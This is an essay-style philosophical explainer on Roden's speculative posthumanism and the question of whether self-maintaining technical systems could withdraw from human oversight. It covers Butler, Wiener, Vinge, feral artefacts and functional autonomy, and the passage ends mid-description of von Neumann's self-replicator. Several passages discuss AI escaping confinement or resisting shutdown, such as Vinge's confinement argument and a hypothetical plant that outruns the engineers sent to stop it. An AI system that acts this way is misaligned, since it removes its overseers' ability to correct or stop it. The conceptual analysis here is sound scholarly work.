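# Posthuman futures and the control of technology: could functionally autonomous systems withdraw from human oversight?

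## The question and its origins

Speculative posthumanism is the view that human technical activity could one day produce beings or systems that no longer belong to the human world. The philosopher David Roden named the view and has defended it most fully. As well as a metaphysical question, the view raises the practical question of whether something people make could come to sustain itself, pursue purposes nobody gave it, and become impossible for anyone to correct or stop.

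Suppose a mining company builds an automated plant in a desert. Solar panels power it, its machines dig and smelt ore, and an on-site workshop makes replacement parts for everything, including the panels and the workshop's own tools. The company goes bankrupt and the staff leave. An ordinary plant would stop within weeks, when a bearing failed or a delivery didn't arrive, but this one keeps running. After thirty years, it has replaced all its original parts.

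In *The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden (2013) pointed out that the artificial intelligence of the time still needed people to build and maintain it and other human artefacts to power it. He used the word "feral" for an artefact that no longer has such needs and functions and replicates outside the human network, as a farm animal's descendants may do once they have gone wild.

### Three uses of "posthuman"

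Writers use the word "posthuman" for at least three different things. Transhumanists, who want people to overcome human limits through technology, use it for an enhanced human. Nick Bostrom's definition is typical: a posthuman has at least one central capacity (health span, cognition or emotional disposition) far above anything a living human could reach without new technology. *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism* (Roden, 2010) gives examples of possible means, from modafinil, a drug that some people already take to improve learning and working memory, to speculative implants that would connect the brain to computers. Transhumanists still judge such enhancements by human values. A commentator for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), summarizing Roden's terms, observes that they often want more of what humanists already prize, such as reason, intelligence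 and autonomy.

Critical posthumanists in the academic humanities, including Katherine Hayles, Donna Haraway and Cary Wolfe, reject the idea of the human being as a unified, rational self separate from its tools and surroundings. Their view is compatible with that of the philosopher Andy Clark, who holds that minds extend into the things people think with. Roden gives the example of a long calculation on paper, where the marks on the page serve as part of the person's memory and so count as part of the thinking. Hayles uses "posthuman" to mean the end of a certain conception of the human, and she expects humanity itself to continue.

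Speculative posthumanists use "posthuman" to mean a nonhuman successor, the sense that bears on the control of technology. Roden claims only that our descendants "could cease to be human by virtue of a history of technical alteration". He includes among these descendants our biological offspring, artificial intelligences, synthetic organisms and uploaded minds, provided that some technical process leads back to us. On his account, a descendant ceases to be human when it stops belonging to the Wide Human, his term for the connected system of people, domesticated animals, tools, languages and institutions. He calls that break "disconnection".

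The claim does not imply that posthumans would be better or worse than us. Roden's example is the Borg of *Star Trek*, a collective with great technical powers whose members have lost the capacity for personal reflection. Bostrom's criteria are based on growth in the very capacities that the Borg suppress, yet Roden considers the Borg a conceivable kind of posthuman life. Conversely, a woman who lives to three hundred with a perfect memory but still takes part in ordinary human society would be posthuman by Bostrom's definition and clearly human by Roden's.

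Clark's work also supplies an objection to the speculative use of "posthuman". If people have always absorbed tools into their bodies and minds, the next generation of tools only continues that process, and Clark concludes that anyone who appreciates this will stop believing in a posthuman future. Roden accepts the premise but rejects the conclusion. He argues that a self that depends on larger systems can change when those systems change or combine with others, so the history that made us part machine does not guarantee that its later products will still include us. He concedes that such a break would have no precedent. The Wide Human has been through revolutions, including the shift from hunting and gathering to settled life, but no part of it has yet come to function outside it. Roden successfully defends the possibility of a break, since the fact that every earlier tool stayed inside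 the network does not show that every later one must. But his argument gives no reason to expect that any particular tool will leave.

### Steering and oversight

"Loss of control" is as ambiguous as "posthuman". It can mean the loss of steering, which is the ability to choose which technologies come about and how they spread, or the loss of oversight, which is the ability to observe, correct and stop a particular system.

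A society can oversee a technology even if nobody steered its development. Roden notes that the syntax of modern programming languages rests on formal languages that mathematicians and philosophers such as George Boole and Gottlob Frege developed in the nineteenth century. Their work looked like a rarefied intellectual enquiry, and without an industrial model to go by, no forecaster of the period could have predicted its effect on the world. Nobody steered the development from Boole's algebra to an economy that runs on computers, but the owner of a desktop computer can still switch it off.

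The reverse case can be built from an example by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, whose book *Cybernetics* dealt with control and communication in organisms and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) considered a learning machine that decides when to press the button in a "push-button war". Its programmers cannot train it on real wars, so they train it on war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. Suppose that only one government has the technology, debates at length whether to build the machine, and builds exactly one. The government has steered the technology well, but if the machine acts faster than the government's officers can follow, they will not learn that they should have stopped it until it has acted.

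Wiener kept the two problems apart. Most of his paper concerns machines that outpace the people in charge of them. Near the end he turns to the opposite mismatch, in which science develops so slowly that fifty years of it are like a day in a person's life. An individual scientist can contemplate only a small part of this process, and can only partly check whether it still serves the goals he cares about.

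The difference between steering and oversight affects what counts as evidence and as a remedy. For example, the unplanned spread of the motor car is not evidence that drivers cannot brake. Research funding, bans and treaties are ways to steer technology, while monitoring, restricted access and off switches are ways to oversee it.

Withdrawal is narrower than the loss of oversight. A system withdraws only when it passes beyond oversight that its overseers want to keep. The desert plant's owners walked away, so it has not withdrawn. It would withdraw if a new owner bought the site and sent engineers to shut it down, and its machines restored each circuit faster than the engineers could cut it.

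### From Butler to Roden

The idea is older than the computer. On 13 June 1863, less than four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* and signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, then a young sheep farmer. He proposed, half in jest, that machines form a new kingdom of life beside the animal and the vegetable, and that usefulness to humans shapes their evolution as natural selection shapes that of animals. He wrote that the pocket watch descended from the cumbersome clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction.

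Butler then asked what creature would succeed man as master of the earth, and answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". Humans would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to humans, and would probably live well. The machines would have good reason to treat people kindly, because they would still need people to feed them, repair them and bring their young into the world. He granted that machines already helped to make other machines, but thought it a remote prospect that two steam engines would mate and produce young. He proposed destroying every machine immediately. If readers replied that this was impossible, he wrote, their reply proved that their servitude had begun.

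The machines in Butler's letter rule while they still depend on their subjects, so they would not count as posthuman in Roden's sense: they remain working parts of the Wide Human until they can reproduce without us. Showing that machines are supreme is therefore different from showing that they are independent. Butler's closing inference, that we are not in charge of machines if we cannot safely give them up, is also hard to reconcile with his own analogy. He remarks that if all the animals in Great Britain died and the country were cut off from abroad, a fearful number of human lives would be lost, yet he does not doubt that the British rule their cattle. If people can rule cattle while depending on them, they can do the same with machines, so the harm that giving machines up would cause does not show who is in charge. According to *A First Year in Canterbury Settlement With Other Early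 Essays*, the editor Festing Jones later connected the letter with the genesis of Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

In *The Technological Society*, the French thinker Jacques Ellul (1954) moved the discussion from machines to "technique", his term for the whole body of rational methods in every field, including police work and propaganda. He held that technique evolves through combinations of earlier techniques, without purpose or plan. Six years later, Wiener returned to Butler's prediction and cited draughts-playing programs that beat their own programmers after ten to twenty hours of practice. He was answering people who assumed that a machine must stay subject to its makers because it can produce only what they have put into it.

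By the 1970s such complaints were common enough for the political theorist Langdon Winner to study them as a genre. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) used the title phrase, acknowledging Ellul, as a general label for every view that technology has somehow escaped human control. He thought the notion "patently bizarre", at least on the surface, and wanted to know why so many level-headed people had come to believe it.

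In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) forecast the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called what would follow the "Post-Human era". He argued that bans would fail because competitors would get the technology first, and that confinement would fail because a much faster mind would find a way out.

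Roden treated Vinge's scenario as one of many possible routes to a posthuman future. He drew from it the weaker and more plausible claim that technical activity might generate forms of life significantly alien to ours, whether or not machines ever improve their own intelligence without limit. His book *Posthuman Life* (2014) added an account of agency that doesn't depend on human psychology. It is based on functional autonomy, roughly a system's ability to use its surroundings to maintain itself. The book also argued that each technique tends to create more opportunities for further techniques, in its own field and in others, so nobody fully controls where technology as a whole is going. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews found the chapter on this claim the most thought-provoking in the book, and drew from it the worry that people will flag dangerous technologies too late.

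### The argument in five steps

Put together, these ideas yield an argument about control. It is a reconstruction, since no single author states all five steps in this form.

1. Something that human technical activity produces could become functionally autonomous. It could maintain itself without depending on any function that it serves for humans.
2. Nothing guarantees that it would share our kind of agency or our values.
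3. Nobody steers the technical change that might produce it.
4. Nobody can foresee its arrival and its nature in time.
5. Such systems could therefore leave human oversight before anyone had decided to allow it.

Roden comes nearest to holding the first four steps, but he does not go on to the fifth as a warning. He argues that people could judge a posthuman life only once one existed, and that this gives us an interest in making posthumans or becoming them. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews found the book's ending surprisingly optimistic given what came before it. Wiener and Vinge do warn that machines may escape their overseers, but they base their warnings on the machines' speed and intelligence. Neither property appears in steps 1 to 4, so the desert plant could be slow and rather unintelligent.

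Steps 1 and 2 concern what is possible, whereas steps 3 and 4 describe the actual state of technology and human foresight. Historical evidence can therefore count for or against steps 3 and 4. The conclusion is only that such systems could leave, which can be true even if it is very unlikely that any will.

The move to step 5 has a further difficulty. Step 3 is about steering, so it does not establish step 5, which is about oversight. Suppose that nobody planned or foresaw the desert plant's independence. An inspector might still notice, on the day the workshop made its first solar panel, that the plant no longer needed its suppliers, and have it shut down that afternoon. To rule this out, the argument needs the further premise that by the time people recognise such a system for what it is, they can no longer stop it. Wiener offers one version when he remarks that we may not know until too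 late when to turn a fast machine off. Roden's claim is weaker. He expects evidence of danger to appear only when technical change is already "poised for disconnection", and whether people then have time to act depends on how long it stays poised.

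## What makes something posthuman

Whether the desert plant had become posthuman would depend on the definition. Under Nick Bostrom's definition, an inspector would measure the plant's abilities. Under Roden's, the inspector would check whether the plant still depended on people or did anything for them, regardless of its intelligence.

### The Wide Human and its descendants

Roden separates two senses of "human". In the narrow sense, it means the biological species *Homo sapiens*. In the wide sense, it means anything that belongs to a system he calls the Wide Human. A thing belongs as long as it relies on the system to keep functioning and contributes at least a little to the system's operations. A mobile phone qualifies because it needs a charger and a network, and its owner gets things done with it. People are human in both senses, while a toothbrush is human only in the wide sense. A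 head louse depends on people but contributes nothing, so it is presumably not part of the Wide Human.

The definition is circular because it uses the Wide Human to define what belongs to the Wide Human. The obvious fix is to start with a population of people and trace outwards to whatever they rely on that also relies on them.

Roden draws the boundary so widely partly because techniques helped to shape the human species. Dairy farming favoured genes for digesting milk in adulthood, so the first herders unwittingly changed their descendants' bodies. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon has proposed that early symbol use likewise favoured brains that were good at learning language. Today, cities and financial markets depend on people as an animal depends on its organs, and people depend on tools for much of their thinking, as with the long calculation on paper. Roden concludes that any posthumans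 that emerge will come from this whole network of people and technology.

He therefore needs a notion of descent that covers machines as well as children. An entity is a wide human descendant if it results from a technically mediated process and either of two clauses holds:

- A. Some part of the Wide Human caused the process, whether that part is biological, technological or a mixture.
- B. A wide human descendant caused the process.

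Clause A covers the first generation without using the term Roden is defining, and clause B adds every later generation. If a laboratory builds a robot and that robot builds another, the first descends from us by clause A and the second by clause B, and the chain can continue after humans have died out.

Read strictly, clause B excludes the offspring of engineered organisms that escape and multiply by ordinary cell division, because they need no technique to do so. Roden's earlier wording in *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis* avoids this problem by requiring only a "replicative or productive process". In the later essay, he also allows technique to mediate descent to any degree, so he probably intends the broader reading. On that reading, descent also includes exhaust fumes and bomb craters, which result from technical processes that people cause, so descent alone cannot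 make anything posthuman.

The disconnection thesis supplies the rest. A wide human descendant is posthuman if and only if it meets one of two conditions:

- I. Technical alteration has caused it to stop belonging to the Wide Human.
- II. It is a wide descendant of something that meets condition I.

Condition II covers beings that begin life outside the Wide Human (WH). A machine that other posthuman machines build on the Moon has never belonged to WH, so it cannot stop belonging. But the condition also applies to a descendant that comes back and takes a job in a human city. *The King of Weird Futures*, a review on the blog Utopia or Dystopia, quotes the wording in Roden's 2014 book, which adds "outside WH" to condition II so that a returning lineage can become human again.

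### Why "alteration" and not "enhancement"

Most writers on the subject speak of enhancement. The philosopher Allen Buchanan points out that this word carries only a limited value judgement, because enhancing a capacity means making it work more effectively, which may not benefit its owner. Sharper hearing, for example, could make life in a noisy flat miserable. Roden thinks that even this limited judgement rules out some routes to posthumanity.

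Roden imagines a technology of shared "non-symbolic workspaces" that would let people think together in a rich but wordless way. If language then fell out of use, people might lose propositional attitudes, which are mental states whose content a sentence can express, such as the belief that snow is white. They would have lost a central human capacity and gained one for which we have no concept. Calling this an enhancement would require a common scale for weighing the gain against the loss. Roden notes that the term "alteration" presupposes no such scale.

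Because "alteration" is a neutral word, it also covers a process that left our descendants far less capable than we are, and it seems odd to call such descendants posthuman. Roden replies that they would be unlikely to leave the Wide Human, although he doesn't rule it out. His reply assumes that independence takes a good deal of ability, but bacteria, which are far less capable than we are, live very well without us.

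### Bostrom, Agar and the human essence

Roden uses the same argument to support "alteration" and to reject Bostrom's definition of a posthuman as a being that greatly exceeds us in some central capacity. That definition leaves out beings who exchange one kind of mind for another.

Malík (2022), in *Wrestling with the Posthuman*, challenges the claim, often made by transhumanists, that enhancement doesn't differ in principle from therapy and that anyone who takes vitamins has already started. He asks why a daily aspirin doesn't then eventually make a person posthuman, and where the threshold lies. He adds that enhancing a thing normally produces a better thing of the same kind. An aircraft carrier is still a ship, as a Greek trireme was, but a car is a different kind of thing from a horse.

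Both points damage the transhumanist account of how people would become posthuman, but not Bostrom's definition. Taking aspirin does not raise anyone above the present human maximum, and "greatly" is vague only in the way that "tall" is. Bostrom can also use "posthuman" to name a level, as "centenarian" names an age, without claiming that anyone who reaches it has become a new kind of thing. For questions of control, however, his definition picks out the wrong property, since a person with a superb memory may be easy to oversee and a machine with limited abilities may be very hard to stop if it can run without people.

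The bioethicist Nicholas Agar bases his account of the posthuman on Ernst Mayr's biological species concept, which distinguishes species by reproductive isolation. When a barrier to interbreeding stops genes from flowing between two populations, the differences between them build up. According to Roden, Agar proposes that posthumans would arise if and only if radical enhancement created such a barrier between the enhanced and everyone else.

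Mayr's concept applies to creatures that reproduce sexually, so it can't be used to classify artificial intelligences or uploaded minds. Roden argues that it might not even work for biological posthumans, because if people routinely moved genes between species by artificial means, a barrier to mating would no longer do much to keep populations apart. Agar's proposal also has a strange implication. Suppose that some parents give their children an extra pair of chromosomes, which prevents them from having children with unmodified people, and that the children grow up to be teachers and bus drivers. Agar's criterion would classify them as posthuman. Roden keeps Agar's idea that a population splits off, but he replaces the barrier to mating with a barrier to taking part in human society, so by his criterion these teachers and bus drivers are as human as anyone else.

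An essentialist looks for a property that something must have to be human, such as rationality. Any descendant of humans that lost this property through technology would be posthuman. Roden grants that this approach is simple and would let people judge some futures in advance. He compares it to negative theology, which describes God only by what God is not. If the capacity for moral deliberation is part of the human essence, we already know one thing that a path to posthumanity could destroy, and we can ask how bad the loss would be.

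He objects that essences play no part in the best scientific explanations of how living and social things arise. Natural selection produces species by acting on small differences between organisms, without a template. Roden draws on the philosopher Manuel DeLanda, who defends a "flat ontology", an account of what exists in which the world is "made exclusively of unique, singular individuals". These individuals differ in size and duration but not in status. On this view, an organism is an individual, and a species is a larger individual with organisms as its parts, not a type that the organisms exemplify. The Wide Human is also an individual, with cities and languages among its parts.

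DeLanda holds that a part of such a whole can detach and exist independently, even if the whole cannot do without it. Becoming posthuman is then a bit like a plant cutting taking root. A botanist can establish that the cutting has separated from the parent plant without deciding what the essence of the plant is.

The disconnection thesis doesn't require this whole picture. Roden says it makes references to a human essence unnecessary but is compatible with there being one. Critics had argued that speculative posthumanists must believe in a human essence, since otherwise posthumans would have nothing to lack. Roden answered that things can differ significantly without differing in their essential properties, and the reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews found the answer convincing. In *Disconnection at the Limit*, Roden (2018) says more bluntly that if there is an essential human nature,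 nobody knows what it is, so we had best get by without it.

An essentialist has two good answers. First, not every science resembles evolutionary biology. In chemistry, gold's atomic number explains much of its behaviour, and nothing with a different atomic number is gold. Science in general therefore doesn't rule out essences, though this example doesn't show that humans have one. Second, an essentialist may want the human essence for moral purposes. Someone who thinks that people matter because they can deliberate need not claim that deliberation explains the origin of the species.

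The most awkward objection for Roden is that his own criterion seems to make belonging to the Wide Human an essential property, although a relational one, if nothing outside it can be widely human. Roden can reply that belonging is only a relation between part and whole, as when a wheel belongs to a bicycle. But a wheel removed from a bicycle is still a wheel, and the essentialist will say that a person who leaves the human network is likewise still a human being.

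### Hard cases

In the 2018 paper, Roden stipulates that only agents can disconnect. Without that rule, he says, every hulk, ruin and discarded mobile phone would become posthuman once it lost its human use. He requires only minimal agency: something qualifies if it maintains itself to some degree, even if it doesn't reflect or speak. The table applies the 2013 conditions with and without the agency requirement.

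| Case | Without the agency requirement | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Toothbrush in use | Widely human | No change |
| Discarded phone | Posthuman if a technical alteration ended its use | Not posthuman |
| Feral pig | Not posthuman, unless alteration is what lets it live wild | No change |
| Escaped engineered microbe | Posthuman if alteration is what lets it live outside | No change |
| Unaltered people living apart | Not posthuman | No change |
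| Borg-like society | Posthuman, members included | Posthuman as a collective; a single member perhaps not |
| People who think without sentences | Posthuman once they separate from us | No change, unless agency requires language |

Roden introduced the agency requirement to exclude cases like the discarded phone, but most discarded phones are excluded without it. They left the Wide Human because their owners threw them away, not because of a technical alteration. The requirement matters if a faulty software update ruined the phone, because a technical alteration has then put it outside the Wide Human and only its lack of agency stops it from being posthuman.

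Feral animals are harder to exclude. Roden describes posthumans as feral technological entities and counts a pet pig as widely human. *The Feral at Home* describes how settlers brought domesticated British pigs to Australia, where some escaped or were set free, and their descendants have lived for generations without human husbandry. These pigs find their own food and bear their own young, so they easily pass the test of agency. They are also posthuman by a shorter version of Roden's thesis from 2018, in which a thing is posthuman if it or its ancestors originated in the Wide Human and it now acts outside it.

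Roden's account requires more independence than the word "feral" implies. The editorial *Feral Theory* quotes a definition by Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka, who apply the word to domesticated animals and their descendants who have escaped direct human control. A street dog that lives on kitchen scraps is feral in this sense but still depends on the human network for food. The Australian pigs are more independent than the dog, although they also interact with people, as pests to farmers and quarry for hunters.

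Roden's best defence is that a posthuman's autonomy must be due to a technological alteration in its powers, as he says in the same paper. Breeders altered the pig, but its ability to live in the bush comes from the wild boar, and it got out because there was a gap in the fence or an owner opened the gate. This defence is sound, but it means that the short version of the thesis omits a necessary condition. It also makes the verdict depend on a detail of how the pigs were altered. If a breeder had edited their genes to resist a disease that kills every unmodified pig in the bush, their offspring would be posthuman.

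The causal defence fails for an engineered microbe. Suppose a company engineers a soil bacterium to digest a mineral that no natural organism can use, and the bacterium escapes and spreads through rock where nothing else lives. It came from the Wide Human, a technical alteration let it leave, and it maintains and copies itself, so it meets every condition so far for being posthuman. Roden could accept this, or he could appeal to another passage in the 2018 paper, which refers to "powerful" nonhuman agents, though power isn't a condition in the disconnection thesis itself. He could also require a richer kind of agency, with plans or reasons. But he wants to leave room for posthumans who have neither, and any requirement that excludes bacteria risks excluding some of them too. Accepting the microbe seems the better choice. It is odd to call a bacterium posthuman, but it should count for anyone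 concerned with control, because its makers can no longer starve it by withholding supplies.

The essentialist's question about the wheel also arises for people who live apart from the global economy. If the Wide Human is one planet-wide network, islanders who trade with nobody and make everything they use are outside it, yet they are plainly agents. The short version of the thesis would therefore make them posthuman, which is absurd. The 2013 conditions avoid this result because no technical alteration caused the islanders' separation. This verdict is right, but the reason for it is doubtful, because it implies that the islanders have left the Wide Human and are not posthuman only because of how they left.

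It would be more natural to say that the islanders never left. Roden gives this some support when he writes that a disconnection could follow wherever beings have properties that make their feasible forms of association disjoint from ours. The islanders could trade with us, learn our languages and marry us, so their forms of association aren't disjoint from ours. But Roden presents disjointness as a route to disconnection, not a definition of it. As a definition, it would put the pigs back inside, since a farmer could pen and feed them again. It might do the same for the desert plant, if the plant could sell us its metal but doesn't. Roden has to choose between defining disconnection as actual independence, which puts the islanders outside, and defining it as an inability to associate with us, which keeps some very independent things inside.

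The agency requirement can determine whether the Borg collective or the individual drone counts as posthuman. If a Borg-like society grew out of ours and needed nothing from us, the collective would maintain itself and so count as an agent. A single drone that dies when it loses its link to the others might not. The collective would then be the posthuman, and the drones would be its parts.

Learning to think without sentences would not by itself make people posthuman. If they still staff hospitals and use the power grid, they belong to the Wide Human. Roden treats the capacity to form propositional attitudes as a filter on who can take part in human society, much as incompatible sexual organs keep species apart. People without that capacity might gradually separate from the Wide Human. If agency required language, as some followers of Kant hold, these people would no longer be agents and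 so could never become posthuman. Roden chose his thin notion of agency partly to avoid this result.

### Where "outside" begins

This disconnection could take many generations, and Roden accepts that it may remain partial. Some of the wordless thinkers might keep a vestigial ability to talk with us. This vagueness is not a serious fault, since speciation is also gradual and biologists can still tell a horse from a donkey. A bigger problem is that dependence has several dimensions. If the desert plant made its own power and machine parts but bought its computer chips from one foreign supplier, it would produce nearly all its materials by weight but still depend entirely on that supplier. To someone who wants to stop the plant, that one dependence may matter more than all the ones it has shed.

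Roden later went beyond admitting vagueness and wrote that the disconnection thesis contains no criteria for determining when disconnection occurs, because some conceivable agents could rewrite their own structure so freely that we would not recognise them as agents. He also came to suspect that the Wide Human is only another flattering picture of "us". The first concession is less damaging than it sounds, because an inspector could still read the desert plant's order book even if unrecognisable agents existed. The second would undo the definition, since without a Wide Human there is nothing for posthumans to disconnect from. Anyone who wants to use the concept has good reason to stay with the 2013 version.

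The reviewer for Utopia or Dystopia doubts that disconnection from the Wide Human is the right thing to look for. He repeats Clark's objection that any successor might only continue what came before, and he also questions the role of isolation. Roden likens disconnection to the formation of species, and animals isolated on an island do diverge quickly. But technology now develops everywhere at once, and the Wide Human has far more leverage than any enclave, so the reviewer expects something truly disruptive to come from inside. He may well be right about where upheaval would start. But Roden's definition identifies independence, so someone who uses it to look for the most dramatic changes will miss many of them. For example, a machine that ran the world's finances by methods nobody understood, but still needed technicians to replace its disks, would transform human life without being posthuman.

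The definition also leaves open what posthumans would be like. An artificial intelligence, an uploaded mind and a synthetic organism could all satisfy it while having almost nothing else in common. Roden replies that it should leave this open, because there are no posthumans yet and nobody has any substantive information about them. His reply is fair, since a word like "orphan" is useful even though it doesn't describe a child's character.

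But because the definition doesn't specify what posthumans would be like, it cannot support any claim that they would be alien. In the early abstract, Roden used the name "disconnection thesis" for the possibility that posthuman lives might be inaccessible to human thought or beyond comparison by human values. By 2013 he was using the name for the definition instead, and he said explicitly that disconnection implies nothing about whether posthumans would be strange. A community whose members edited their genes to live on the sea floor and needed nothing from land would be posthuman by the 2013 conditions, even if they spoke English and worried about their children's schooling. The claim that posthumans might not share our kind of agency or our values therefore needs a separate argument.

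## What functional autonomy is

On Roden's account, an agent only has to maintain itself. Its "functional autonomy" is its capacity to exploit the world to survive while becoming useful to other things in turn. This capacity comes in degrees. Arthritis reduces a person's functional autonomy by limiting what she can do with her surroundings, while getting fitter or learning a skill increases it. The desert plant gained some autonomy when its workshop first made a bearing, and would lose some if a sandstorm buried half its panels.

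### Functions without a designer

Chapter 6 of *Posthuman Life* derives functional autonomy from an account of functions. *ポストヒューマン状況に立ち現れた＜倫理＞* (根村, 2023), a Japanese study of Roden's ethics, explains how the chapter departs from two older accounts. Aristotle held that an organ's function comes from a fixed form that sets the organism's ends. Kant treated functions as something people bring to nature when they try to explain it. For Roden, a function is a real relation of dependence inside a system that maintains itself. Pumping is a function of the heart because the body's other processes depend on it and it depends on them. Nobody has to intend a function, so a program could acquire one by accident if other programs gradually came to rely on it.

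The dependence has to be mutual. A green plant depends on sunlight, but the nuclear reactions in the sun don't depend on the plant, so sunlight is part of the plant's surroundings and not one of its functions.

The system must also actively maintain itself, a requirement Roden takes from the philosophers John Collier and Cliff Hooker. A living body does this by responding to what happens to it, by sweating, clotting or looking for food, and each response relies on many others. A granite boulder doesn't meet the requirement, because it lasts for millions of years just by being hard.

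With these pieces in place, Roden defines functional autonomy in five steps:

1. At a given time, an autonomous system has certain functions, which are the interdependent processes it needs in order to exist at that time.
2. Whatever a function needs in order to occur is a value for that function. A value can be a thing, a state, a resource or the proper working of another function.
3. When a system produces a function, it takes on that function's values as its own.
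4. A system actively acquires functions by producing functions that have value for other autonomous systems.
5. An autonomous system that takes on values and acquires functions is functionally autonomous.

Making nectar requires water, so a flower that makes nectar takes on a need for water, and water is a value for that function. Nectar has value for bees, and by making it the flower in effect gets them to carry its pollen as they feed. "Value" here doesn't depend on feelings or opinions, so water would be a value for the flower even if no creature had ever valued anything.

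Step 4 excludes too much if it is a strict condition. A tapeworm feeds, repairs its tissues and lays eggs but does nothing for its host, and it would be odd to deny it functional autonomy for that reason. It would be even odder to deny it to a posthuman that took what it needed from the world and gave nothing back. Being useful to others is better understood as one way to gain functional autonomy, and it is compatible with independence. A farm cat that lives on mice is useful to the farmer but would survive if he moved away.

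The definition also assumes that we already know what an autonomous system is, since step 1 uses the term. Roden explains the term through self-maintenance. That idea raises no puzzle for the desert plant, but the beings that could rewrite their own structure made him doubt it too. He asks whether maintaining oneself means preserving a boundary, a core temperature or something else, and why a posthuman should have any fixed limits to preserve.

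### Parts that can leave

Roden describes autonomous systems as assemblages, DeLanda's term for wholes with detachable parts. An assemblage has powers that none of its parts has alone, although those powers depend causally on the parts. For example, an orchestra can play a symphony that no violinist could play alone. Roden contrasts this view with holism, in which parts cannot exist apart from their whole.

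Viruses show why Roden wants both processes and movable parts. Outside a cell, a virus is an inert package of genetic material with no metabolism. It would be hard to track a virus from one host to the next by describing only processes, because hardly any occur while it is outside a cell. An assemblage can contain a piece of matter that is inactive for a while and then takes part in new processes elsewhere.

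A part that moves to a new context may also gain powers it never showed before. Roden uses Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari's term "deterritorialization" for a component's break with its settled context. 根村 illustrates the term with human evolution: when our ancestors' front limbs left the ground, they became hands, and a branch that a hand broke off became a tool. A program written to schedule a port's cranes might also be able to run a mine.

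Assemblage theory only modestly supports the claim that something we make could become independent. A heart can exist outside the body it came from, but it will soon die unless a surgeon puts it into another. Whether a detached part keeps itself going depends on the part and on where it ends up.

### Automatic, unsupervised and self-governing

People use "autonomous" for several properties that a system can have without maintaining itself, such as automatic operation. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) distinguishes an automaton, which can carry out complex sequences of operations without human intervention, from an autonomous system, which defines its own identity and norms. A dishwasher is an automaton because it washes, rinses and dries unaided but does nothing to keep itself in existence.

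Artificial intelligence researchers often use "autonomy" differently, to mean how little control a person keeps over a system while it works. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, identify this idea in recent schemes that grade AI systems by level of autonomy. A delivery robot that crosses a city alone all day would get a high grade, even if staff had to charge it every night and replace its tyres every month. Conversely, a wolf that rangers track by radio collar every hour of its life still hunts, heals and raises its young. Close observation therefore does not rule out functional autonomy, and a system that runs unobserved may still depend entirely on others.

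Timaite and Castelle reject measuring agency as a property of an individual. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that people ascribe agency to one another in particular situations, and that observers may reasonably disagree. They also suspect a motive behind such measurement, since a company may escape blame for what its model does if the public comes to see the model as an agent.

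They are right that autonomy depends on relations. A trout has a good deal of functional autonomy in a river and almost none on the bank. But the relevant relation is between the trout and its surroundings, and an observer's opinion doesn't change it. The desert plant's workshop would make the same number of bearings whether or not people in a nearby town regarded the plant as an agent. Their separate point about blame is fair, since a company that builds a self-maintaining machine is still answerable for having built it.

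In the tradition that stems from Kant, autonomy means governing oneself by reasons. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes Roden's description of Kantian agents, who "determine their principles of action by reflecting and deliberating". Kantian and functional autonomy can conflict. A prisoner on hunger strike exercises a high degree of Kantian autonomy by acting on a principle at great harm to herself, while her functional autonomy falls every day. Functional autonomy also doesn't require principles, since a bacterium has it. Roden's measure doesn't depend on whether a true agent must be capable of reasoning, which is disputed.

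The reviewer wanted Roden to say more about the difference between an agent and a moral agent. The complaint is justified, since readers may assume that an "autonomous" system can bear responsibility. Functional autonomy gives no reason to assume this, because a machine might maintain itself, as a tapeworm does, without being capable of guilt.

### Theories of living organization

The concepts closest to functional autonomy come from theoretical biology. In the 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term "autopoiesis", or self-production, for what they took to be the defining organization of living things. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces its own components and the boundary that separates it from its surroundings. A cell, for example, makes enzymes that help to make its membrane, and the membrane holds the enzymes together.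 A car factory is not autopoietic because it makes cars rather than its own parts.

Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, use this idea to argue for a much larger conclusion, that only autopoietic life can be a conscious subject. They grant that an AI system, like any physical system, needs energy and must get rid of its waste, but deny that it actively maintains its own integrity as an organism does. Roden's notion includes no such claim about consciousness and requires less of a system. A hermit crab protects itself with a shell that a snail made. Likewise, a desert plant that repaired itself with machines scavenged from abandoned mines could have a great deal of functional autonomy while producing few of its own components.

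Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, philosophers of biology, developed a related idea called closure of constraints. A constraint channels a process without being consumed by it over the relevant period, as the wall of an artery channels blood. Constraints form a closed set when each one depends on others in the set to maintain it and helps maintain others. For example, the arteries carry blood to the heart muscle, and the heart pumps the blood that keeps the arteries alive. A candle flame keeps itself going by melting wax and drawing in air, but it lacks this closure because it doesn't maintain the wick.

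Closure closely resembles Roden's rule that functions must depend on one another, but closure and functional autonomy measure different things. A bacterium that can live on only one sugar and a bacterium that can live on fifty both have closure, because the constraints in each cell maintain one another. The second has more functional autonomy because it can survive in more places.

### Making a copy

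Self-reproduction is another capacity that people easily confuse with self-maintenance. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. It seems as though it couldn't, because a factory has to be more complicated than its product: it contains both the plans and the equipment for following them. Von Neumann's solution was an imaginary machine adrift in a reservoir of simple ready-made parts. It has three working units:

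- A constructor, A, reads a coded description of any machine and builds that machine from the parts.
- A copier, B, duplicates any description without carrying it out.
- A controller, C, makes the other two units act in order and joins their products.

The machine also carries a tape with a description of A, B and C, which can be written d(A + B + C). Reproduction then goes as follows:

1. The controller passes the tape to the constructor, which builds a new A, B and C.
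2. The controller passes the same tape to the copier, which makes a second tape.
3. The controller puts the second tape into the new machine and releases it.

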